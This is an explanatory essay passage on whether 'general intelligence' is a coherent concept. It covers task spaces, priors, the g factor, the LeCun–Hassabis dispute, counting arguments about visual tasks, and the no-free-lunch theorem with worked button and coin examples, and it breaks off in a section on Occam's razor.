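# Is general intelligence a coherent concept? Human learning on new tasks and the standard no system could meet

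## What "general" could mean

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to handle many kinds of task rather than one or a few. Psychologists have studied something under that name in people for more than a century. In artificial intelligence (AI) research it is a goal, and several companies have set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on games and machine learning, describes AGI as the intelligence of a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Some researchers object that there is no such thing to build, because nothing has general intelligence, including people.

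If "general" means competent at everything, nothing is general. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, two examples from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), and every machine has gaps too. If it only means competent at what people do, people are general by definition, and the word may mean no more than "human-like". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues call this circular in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Yann LeCun, a co-author, had argued publicly with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind over the same point in December 2025. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" is not a fixed standard, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and available tools.

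### One board game, two questions

In a made-up board game, two players take turns placing stones on a seven-by-seven grid, and whoever completes a line of four loses. A person who has never seen this game can read the rules and start playing, though probably not very well. Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have played it at all, because it accepted only chess positions and returned only chess moves.

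Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested how well people reason about unfamiliar games. They built 121 grid games, nearly all new to their more than 1,000 participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how the game would end. For the 78 games whose outcome under perfect play the researchers could calculate, the estimates followed the correct answers fairly closely (R² = 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match). In another experiment, 302 people played each other at a selection of the games, one round per game. A simple model that searches one step ahead and favours moves that extend its own line or block the opponent's matched their moves better than random play or a model of expert play that searches about five moves deep. This suggests that newcomers play sensibly but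 not expertly. However, the games all descend from tic-tac-toe, and Collins and colleagues describe them as new within a familiar genre.

Whether we call the person general and the program not general depends on which tasks we count and whether a system must perform them immediately or may learn them first.

The task space is the set of tasks over which someone judges a system's competence, and it can be defined in several ways. The widest space contains all possible tasks, including some that no procedure can carry out, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. That result goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. A smaller space contains the computable tasks, meaning those that a Turing machine can carry out. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. It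 can carry out any step-by-step procedure, from long division to Deep Blue's search for a move, because it never runs out of memory or time. Another space contains the tasks that people can learn, such as Portuguese, plumbing and chess. The tasks that matter to people form yet another set. It includes predicting how a protein folds, which no unaided person can do, and leaves out memorizing a page of random digits, which many people could do but nobody needs. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions of AGI by much the same scopes; the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, belongs with the tasks that matter to people.

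Most of the disagreement is between two standards. A system with unrestricted generality would be competent at every possible task, or able to learn it, however foreign the task is to people. It would learn a board game in forty dimensions with ten thousand rules as readily as draughts. A system with human-range generality would be competent at, or able to learn, the tasks that people can do or learn. It could learn the seven-by-seven game, bookkeeping and Portuguese, but might be unable to learn the forty-dimensional game. Deep Blue meets neither standard because it is a narrow system, meaning one that is competent at one or a few tasks and cannot transfer its skill to others.

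Researchers can turn human-range generality into a test. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) take as their task space every game that people have designed or could design for other people, which at least some people must be able to learn and enjoy. They contrast this with spreading the weight over all possible tasks, where most of the games would be ones that nobody would build or want to play. As a small sample of the human space, they had a language model rebuild 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, then gave 106 people two minutes at each of ten games. The best of seven AI models, all from 2025, averaged 8.5% of the median human score. That figure applies only to those models and that set-up. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and the harness (the software that determines what a model sees and can do in a test) paused the game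 every second to ask for moves. The design is of more lasting interest because it sets a human standard that a machine can clearly fail but could in principle meet.

The other choice is between performing and learning. Performing means doing a task without further training, and learning means acquiring the skill once the task is given. Deep Blue could only perform. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2018, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned each by playing millions of games against itself. It could presumably have learned the seven-by-seven game this way too, though with far more practice than a person gets in an evening. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces the split to the founders of the field. Marvin Minsky had in mind machines that do what would require intelligence if people did it, and John McCarthy had in mind machines that handle tasks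 for which nobody has prepared them. Chollet sides with learning and would measure intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

Some recent definitions of general intelligence set a standard for learning, and others set one for performance. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. This is a learning standard with no restriction on the tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which a fully general system handles the whole range of human cognitive tasks. This standard is limited to the human range and appears to concern performance. The distinction between learning and performance is not always clear, because learning a new skill is also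 something people do, and some lists of required tasks include it.

### What a learner brings to a task

A prior is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any of it. *The Othello AI Arena* (2025) describes an experienced chess player who tried altered versions of the board game Othello and carried over rules of thumb such as taking the centre first and securing the corners early. The player still misread a new rule that gave extra turns to whoever had fewer pieces, thinking it rewarded moving fast. This was a single player, so the case only illustrates the idea. Deep Blue also had priors, because its engineers wrote chess knowledge into it. Chollet therefore regards its wins as poor evidence of any ability to learn.

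Probability theory gives the term a more exact meaning: the weight that a learner gives to each hypothesis in advance. Suppose someone watches a game without knowing the rules and sees a player win with a line of four that runs through the centre square. Perhaps any line of four wins (hypothesis A), or perhaps only a line through the centre does (hypothesis B). Let the observer start with a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. Both hypotheses imply that a line like this one wins, so by Bayes' rule the new weight on A is

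(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9,

which is exactly what it was before. The preference for A comes entirely from the observer's starting point. It is an example of an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that make a learner prefer some explanations of its data to others. No learner can do without one, since endlessly many rules fit any finite record of play. But a bias that helps in one game can hurt in another, and an observer who leaned heavily towards A would be slow to catch on in a game where only the centre counted.

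### Generality and the g factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed in children's school grades that those who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts that researchers have since found the same pattern many times, across cultures and populations. The single factor that summarizes this pattern is called g, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The explanation for g is unsettled. A single ability may raise all the scores. Or, on the "sampling" account that *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes, any two tests may correlate simply because they draw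 on some of the same basic processes.

The general factor, g, describes how the members of a population differ from one another. Suppose three people take three tests marked out of 100. One scores 1 on every test, another scores 2 and the third scores 3. Each pair of tests correlates perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the differences, even though all three people do very badly on every test. If everyone scored 100 on every test, there would be no differences and so no g to extract. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, make the related point that a population with a high g can still contain a few very specialized individuals.

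Chollet compares g with physical fitness. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* notes that general factors appear in physical ability, as well as in personality and job performance. Someone who runs well probably climbs well too, but that does not mean the human body is suited to every physical task. So the existence of g is not evidence that people have unrestricted generality. It is relevant to human-range generality mainly because some researchers score AI with test batteries borrowed from psychology.

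### From narrow AI to AGI

The founders of AI hoped for generality. One program of the late 1950s was called the General Problem Solver, and McCarthy was still calling for "generality in AI" decades later. Most of the work went into single domains, especially games, because a game's rules limit how much of the world a researcher has to deal with. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that the era of "narrow AI" was well under way. Around the same time a few researchers, among them Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, popularized "artificial general intelligence" as the name for the more general AI that was still missing.

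Claims of progress depend on the speaker's standard. Goldfeder and colleagues cite two publications, from 2023 and 2026, which hold that AGI or human-level AI is already here. Someone who means performing a wide range of human tasks might well agree, but anyone who means competence at every computable task must conclude that it is not here and never will be. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably not agree on the year. The standard also changes over time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that mastery of chess was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, after which it no longer sufficed.

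### An argument that nothing is general

The case against general intelligence has three steps:

1. A system has general intelligence only if it is competent at every task, or can become so.
2. No finite system is competent at every task, or can become so.
3. Therefore no finite system has general intelligence, and this includes people.

The argument is valid, and its claim about finite systems is hard to deny. A system with N bits of memory can be in 2^N different states. Suppose it sees a string of N + 1 binary digits and has to repeat it from memory. There are 2^(N+1) such strings, twice as many as there are states, so at least two of them leave the system in the same state and produce the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. Practice does not help, because it adds no states, and a notebook only makes N larger. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who still find a use for the term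 "general intelligence", accept that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment.

Researchers disagree about whether generality requires competence everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues assume it does when they argue that a definition restricted to a subset of tasks cannot truly be general. Ordinary usage is looser (a general hospital does not treat every disease), and Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat generality as a matter of degree, so that a system is more general if it succeeds across a broader range of goals and environments. They acknowledge that nobody has a neutral way to count and weigh all the possible goals, so "how general is it?" has no single answer. Some comparisons are still possible, since a chess machine is narrower than a person on almost any plausible way of counting.

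Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reject the premise in a different way, by defining generality in terms of difficulty. On their account, a system is fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. They plot an agent's success rate ψ(h) against difficulty h. The area under the curve, Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh, is the agent's capability, and the more abruptly the curve drops from success to failure, the more general the agent is. In their illustration, two agents have the same average score, 0.625. One has some success on each of six tasks but gets every item in one domain wrong, including the easy ones. The other is reliable on easy items but completely fails two of the harder tasks, and it counts as more general. A finite system can meet this standard, but much depends on how one measures difficulty. The measure may come from the task itself, such as the memory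 it needs, or from how many others can solve it. If those others are people, generality is again measured against human ability.

That leaves human-range generality, which drops the premise and is therefore open to the charge of circularity. The charge is partly right, because it is true by definition that people can do what people can do, but the definition doesn't settle how far their range extends. A species might have been able to learn only the tasks its ancestors faced, and researchers can test whether people can learn more than that, and how much more.

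## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagree about how wide the range of human intelligence is and whether it deserves to be called "general". LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, was leaving Meta in late 2025 to found his own company. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of DeepMind, was chief executive of Google DeepMind. Both had a stake in the question, since Hassabis's company was trying to build AGI and LeCun's was going to pursue a different kind of AI from the one its rivals were selling.

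### The exchange of December 2025

In an interview released by the podcast The Information Bottleneck on 15 December 2025, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and our impression of being general is an illusion. He had held this view for years. Choe's *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that AGI does not exist and that "even humans are specialized", though he allowed that human-level AI may be a useful goal. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides of the dispute that followed the interview.

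Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any practical, finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of data it learns from, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns how learning methods perform across all possible problems. But he argued that a general system's architecture would allow it to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

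LeCun answered at length in February 2026, in a paper he wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who co-hosts the podcast. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people can do neither. They doubt that a brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but say that even if it were one, people's finite memory, time and attention would limit them to "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

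LeCun and Hassabis both accept that a finite brain must specialize. Hassabis sets aside limits on memory and time when he asks whether people are general, while LeCun thinks those limits settle the question. They also disagree about how far people can go beyond what evolution prepared them for, and LeCun gives several arguments that they cannot go very far.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun said on the podcast that "we suck" at chess because people cannot search the tree of possible moves fast enough or hold enough of it in memory. A typical position allows roughly 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering about 30⁶ = 729 million lines of play. A person checking one line per second would need about 23 years. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could have checked that many in about four seconds.

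Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult.

This depends on what "objectively good" means. Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess, so in practice the standard is the best program available, and that changes. When a new program beats last year's champion, the old one still plays as well as it did before, and it would be odd to say it is no longer good at chess. Carlsen likewise plays superbly compared with a beginner and badly compared with the latest software, and neither comparison is more objective than the other.

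The comparison with machines does show that practice has limits, since no amount of training would let Carlsen hold hundreds of millions of lines in his head. This counts against unrestricted generality if competence means playing as well as any finite system could. But Hassabis had already conceded that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to decide. Human-range generality requires only that people can learn chess, which millions have done.

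Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that LeCun added route planning and equation solving to his examples in February 2026. Another problem with using machines as the yardstick is that a different program can beat people at each of these tasks. A decathlete would lose the sprint to a sprinter and the javelin to a javelin thrower, but that wouldn't make the decathlete the most specialized of the three. To show that people are narrow, we would have to compare the range of tasks they can learn with the range a single machine can learn.

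Hassabis has also used chess to argue that AI is not yet general. In February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026), he said that the general-purpose models of the time played at almost amateur level. He called their intelligence "jagged" because they could win gold medals in mathematics olympiads and still make elementary mistakes. He said people are not jagged in that way, since an expert will not get a trivial problem wrong. That claim is too strong, because experts sometimes do. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Experts probably make such mistakes less often than those models did, but that is a difference of degree.

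### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. LeCun appealed to this observation on the podcast, saying that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still cannot do what any cat can. He drew a similar contrast in January 2026, when he said that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code but that there were still no domestic robots (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

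People and machines struggle with different tasks, so a task's difficulty depends partly on who or what is doing it. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard partly because of how people are built. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, arguing that the abilities most natural to us are the ones that mattered most for survival, which are not always the simplest.

This is good evidence that human abilities are uneven. It is weaker evidence that people can learn only what evolution prepared them for, because people do learn calculus, slowly and with effort. What is hard for machines also depends on how engineers build them, so the contrast between people and machines partly reflects the engineering of the day as well as human biology. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky predicted that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years, and it took about three times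 as long. Language was very hard for machines until recently, but in January 2026 LeCun explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy".

### What people have invented

In his reply about the invention of chess, Hassabis shifts the question from how well people perform a task to how the task came to exist. Chess is weak evidence of generality because its inventors could design a game that suited human players. Aircraft and physics are better evidence, because a 747 has to fly whether or not its design comes naturally to human minds, and a physical theory has to fit measurements of things that no hunter-gatherer ever encountered.

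These examples pose a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues, who write that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes only the tasks our ancestors faced, aircraft design is outside it, yet people learned it. If the range also includes whatever people can do by reusing older abilities, such as planning, spatial reasoning and making tools, it has no obvious boundary, and calling people specialized tells us little about what they will be unable to learn.

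Hassabis's examples have limits too. Thousands of engineers designed the 747, using drawings, wind tunnels and several centuries of written science, so the aircraft is more direct evidence of what a society can learn than of what a person can. A list of achievements also leaves out every problem that people failed to solve or never noticed, and LeCun believes there are vastly more of those.

### Blind spots

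LeCun argues that people would not notice most gaps in their own intelligence. He says we seem general to ourselves because we can only think of problems we can understand. He made this point in a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* and repeated it in February 2026.

LeCun gave an example in a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. Physicists can describe a container of gas with a few quantities, such as its pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by a simple equation. But a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would need six numbers for the position and momentum of each, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Physicists use the word entropy for the information that the short description leaves out. LeCun suggested that the molecules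 might be moving in some strongly structured way that people are not wired to perceive.

This argument undermines one reason for thinking that people are general, which is that they feel general. They would feel that way with or without large blind spots, so the feeling is not evidence for or against such blind spots. LeCun's structured gas is a possibility, but he offered no evidence for it.

People can also identify some of their own gaps and work around them. Physicists know that they are ignoring the individual molecules and can calculate how much information they leave out. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), Hassabis mentioned thinking in 14 dimensions as something people cannot do. Nobody can picture a 14-dimensional space, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate the distance between two points in it by squaring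 the 14 differences between their coordinates, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Problems that no person could describe would be harder to discuss, since nobody could give an example. LeCun therefore has another argument, which estimates the size of the gap without listing the problems in it.

### Counting what an eye could be asked to recognize

In the same 2019 interview, LeCun pointed out that about a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is on or off at a given moment, and a visual task consists of giving a yes or no answer to each possible pattern. "Is there a face?" is one such task. LeCun asked how many of these tasks are possible.

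In a simplified eye with only two fibres, four patterns are possible: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. A task assigns yes or no to each pattern. For example, "Is any fibre on?" has the answers no, yes, yes, yes, in that order, and "Are the two fibres the same?" has the answers yes, no, no, yes. With two choices for each of four patterns, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tasks. In general, n fibres allow 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) tasks.

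| Fibres | Patterns | Yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

(LeCun gave 2^1,000,000 as the number of tasks in the interview, but that is the number of patterns. The correct figure makes his case stronger.)

Suppose N bits are enough to describe everything about a brain that learning can change. Learning can then put the brain in at most 2^N states, so the brain can learn at most 2^N different tasks. A creature with three fibres and five bits could learn at most 32 of its 256 tasks. It would need eight bits, one for each pattern, to be able to learn them all.

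If we assume that a human brain has 10¹⁴ connections and allow 32 bits for each, then N = 3.2 × 10¹⁵. That would be enough for every possible task on 51 fibres but not on 52. Covering every task on a million fibres would take 2^1,000,000 bits, or about 10^301,030, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

The count is correct, but it applies to every finite system. A computer with a billion times the brain's storage could cover all the tasks on 81 fibres instead of 51, but it would still miss practically all the tasks on a million fibres. If this makes people ridiculously specialized, then every possible computer is too, and the word "specialized" would no longer distinguish a person from Deep Blue.

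It also matters that almost all the missing tasks look like records of coin tosses, with no pattern that would allow a much shorter description. With ten fibres, we can write any task as a list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers. Some tasks have a much shorter description, such as "say yes whenever the first fibre is on". But there are 2^1,024 tasks and fewer than 2^1,005 binary descriptions of 1,004 digits or less. So whatever language we choose for the descriptions, fewer than one task in 500,000 has a description even 20 digits shorter than the full list.

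The only way to learn such a task is to memorize the list. Even a very intelligent learner who has seen 1,023 of the answers can only guess the last one. Failing here shows a limit on memory, which is hard to see as a limit on intelligence because there is nothing to work out. Researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab argue that the tasks a learner can hope to master have a structure they call sparse compositionality. Roughly, such a task breaks down into simpler steps that each depend on only a few inputs. They derive this from the requirement that the task be efficiently computable, and nearly all the tasks in LeCun's count do not meet that requirement.

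LeCun could reply that people also fail at tasks that do have a pattern. For example, nobody could tell at a glance whether the number of active fibres among a million is even, although the rule is very short. However, a person with a printout and a pencil could check one fibre per second and finish in under 12 days. LeCun asked how many tasks the visual cortex can compute, but people can do many that it cannot.

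LeCun's thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve is harder to answer. In it, a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun predicts that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart. The task has plenty of structure. A list of which fibre goes where takes about 18.5 million bits, far less than our estimate of what a brain can store, and a computer could in principle work out the original order, because fibres from neighbouring points tend to switch on together. If LeCun is right, the child would fail because of the brain's inductive bias rather than a lack of storage capacity. That would be a limit on what people can learn, and better evidence of specialization than the count. But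 LeCun presented this as a prediction and cited no experiment.

### What Hassabis would accept as AGI

In February 2026 LeCun still called people "extremely specialised", and he described adaptability as the hallmark of true intelligence. Hassabis also puts learning first. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that "general" refers to general learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge in any domain. Taken literally, his definition is close to unrestricted generality.

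Yet in the same interview Hassabis defined AGI by human-range generality, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, and said that abilities such as thinking in 14 dimensions would be superhuman. He used the same standard in a July essay, quoted in Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), and in an October interview with The Wall Street Journal. By then he was Google DeepMind's chairman, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In January he had forecast AGI in five to ten years, and by October he had shortened that to two to three years, but his definition still referred to the full cognitive range of the human brain.

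LeCun's arguments show at most that "general" is a misleading name for this goal, not that the goal is impossible, and LeCun himself is willing to pursue human-level AI under another name. But Hassabis's version of the human range is very demanding, since it includes the creativity of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart and the bodily control of elite athletes. As a test, he has proposed giving an AI system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive the results Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

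No individual could do everything on that list. Hassabis argues in defence that the human brain's architecture makes each of these achievements possible, even if they are rare. So his standard would require one machine to be capable of all these achievements, which came from different people over many lifetimes.

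## The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis cited the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason every practical system has to specialize somewhat. Others have gone further and concluded from it that general intelligence is mathematically impossible.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a family of results from the 1990s. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) deals with learning, where a method sees some examples and has to predict the rest. It shows that for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, as many problems on which the first predicts better as problems on which the second does. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) deals with optimization, where a method tries possible solutions one at a time in search of a good one. It proves that whatever a method gains on one class of problems it loses on the others, which is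 the sense in which there is no free lunch. In both settings, every method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen if we average uniformly over all possible problems.

### Three buttons and a light

Suppose a box has three buttons, A, B and C, and each either turns on a light or does nothing. We can write the rule for the box as three digits, with 1 for a button that works and 0 for one that doesn't, so under the rule 110, A and B work and C does not. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner presses A and B, sees what happens and has to guess whether C works.

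The learner may see four things (00, 01, 10 or 11), and a strategy fixes a guess for each of them, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Here is how four of them do:

| Rule (A, B, C) | Always guess 0 | Repeat B | Reverse B | Guess 1 if A and B match, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 010 | right | wrong | right | right |
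| 011 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 101 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 110 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Total right | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The other twelve strategies also score four out of eight. The rules come in pairs that match on A and B but differ on C, such as 000 and 001. A learner that sees 00 cannot tell these two apart, so it makes the same guess for both and is right about exactly one. The same is true of the other three pairs.

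More examples don't help. With 20 buttons there are 1,048,576 possible rules, and a learner who has pressed 19 of the buttons still has two rules left, which disagree about the last button. The general proof is similar, because among all the rules that fit the examples so far, each possible label for a new case occurs equally often. With k labels, every method is therefore wrong (k − 1)/k of the time on average. Averaged over every possible way of assigning the categories, a program that sorts pictures into ten categories would mislabel 90% of new pictures.

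The optimization result works similarly. Suppose the task is to find a working button in as few presses as possible, without pressing any button twice. Whatever order we choose, the first press succeeds under four of the eight rules, the second under two more and the third under one more. Under the remaining rule, 000, no button works.

If the learner knows that either all the buttons work or none do, only 000 and 111 remain, and a single press shows which rule holds. Under both rules, "repeat B" is right and "reverse B" is wrong.

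The learner need not be certain of this to benefit from it. Let 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each, and let the other six rules share the remaining half equally, with 1/12 each. A strategy's success rate is then

Σ P(f) × s(f),

where the sum runs over all eight rules, P(f) is the probability of rule f, and s(f) is 1 if the strategy is right under that rule and 0 if it is wrong. For "repeat B" this gives 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and for "reverse B" it gives 1/3. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes a sum of this kind as measuring how well a method is "aligned" with the problems it meets. In the theorem P(f) is 1/8 for every rule, and every strategy comes out at 1/2.

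### What Wolpert concluded

The theorem scores a learner only on cases it has not seen, so remembering the examples does not improve its score. It also requires each guess to be scored as either right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that the equivalence fails for some other scores, such as squared error. A learner that answers "one half" for button C has a squared error of 1/4 every time, while one that always guesses 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 1/2, so the first learner does better even with no information.

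The most important assumption is that all problems count equally. Wolpert uses it as a mathematical tool and does not claim that it describes the world. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Wolpert expressly denied in his 1996 paper that all methods are equivalent in practice. His point is about what anyone can prove without assumptions.

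Wolpert applies the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and picks the one that predicts the held-back part best. In "anti-cross-validation", the researcher would pick the one that predicts it worst. By the theorem, this procedure wins as often as cross-validation. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, and he doubts that any scientist would prefer the alternative. He infers that scientists share an assumption about which problems they are likely to face, although nobody has managed to write it down.

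Wolpert argues that knowing real problems are not all equally likely is not enough to tell us which method to use. In the button example, if the extra probability went to 001 and 110 instead of 000 and 111, "reverse B" would succeed two-thirds of the time and "repeat B" only one-third. To defend "repeat B", we need a reason to expect the buttons to be alike.

### The octopus and the Moon

In 2017, two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence, Chollet used the theorem in an essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly become far more intelligent by designing ever better successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

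Chollet wrote that general intelligence does not exist and that "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, because no method can beat chance across all possible problems. He added that every intelligent system we know of is specialized, and that "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human". He imagined a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean, and doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. A human brain comes with expectations about the body it will control, such as hands that can grab and eyes in a moving head.

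Chollet's octopus example is a better argument than the theorem. He claimed that human intelligence needs those built-in expectations to get started at all, so what makes people quick to learn in one body would hold them back in another. This is a claim about brains, and a theorem about averages can't settle whether it is true.

The appeal to the theorem works only if every possible problem counts equally. Patternless problems then dominate the average, as they did in LeCun's count of the tasks an eye could face, and a person does no better than an octopus or a tossed coin. So any reason the theorem gives for calling people specialized applies equally to the coin. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, had already objected that this reasoning makes general learning "essentially futile", which contradicts experience.

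Yudkowsky replied that the real world is a small, ordered part of the space of possibilities, and that within it some learners are more general than others. He compared four ways of predicting a coin that may not be fair:

- A fixed rule gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every flip. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It can learn any bias.
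- A person can also notice that a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT repeats itself, and predict the next flip with near certainty. Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of about 1/3 for heads each time.
- Solomonoff induction, an idealized method, considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would eventually pick up any pattern that a short program can generate, but no real computer can run it.

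A learner that gives some sequences more probability still has to give others less, but Yudkowsky observed that it loses little by doing so. Over 1,000 coin flips, a learner that always predicts 50–50 gives every possible sequence a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Laplace's rule gives 1,000 heads in a row a probability of 1/1,001, which is about 10²⁹⁸ times as much. If heads and tails come up 500 times each, Laplace's rule gives the sequence about 1/25 of the probability that the 50–50 learner does. Sequences with a roughly even split are so numerous that taking a little probability from each frees enough to make the few lopsided ones enormously more probable.

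Yudkowsky also used the coin to separate two things that Chollet's octopus might show. The human brain's control of movement could resemble the fixed rule, unable to learn anything but a human body. Or it could resemble a Laplace learner that starts out as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Like the fixed rule, this learner starts by giving heads a probability of (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73. But if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, its estimate will drop to about 0.13 after 1,000 flips and 0.08 after 10,000. Both have a strong prior, but the fixed rule would stay at 0.73. Yudkowsky considered it an empirical question which one the brain resembles. He expected that people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, since they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

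He argued that "we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". The Moon has no air and weaker gravity, but it obeys the same physical laws as the Earth, so what people learned on Earth still held there. He conceded that people are not absolutely general. In a universe where the charge of the next electron was unrelated to that of the last one, human learning would stop working.

The Moon landing shows how far human abilities can carry over, though the astronauts brought much of their usual environment with them, including air, and the landing, like the 747, was a collective achievement. It does not show how much of the ordered part of the space people can learn. Yudkowsky himself ranks a person below the Solomonoff learner, which leaves room for many regularities that no person would ever spot.

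### Occam's razor as a prior

Claiming that the world is ordered requires a measure of order. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. A very short program can print a million ones, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long.

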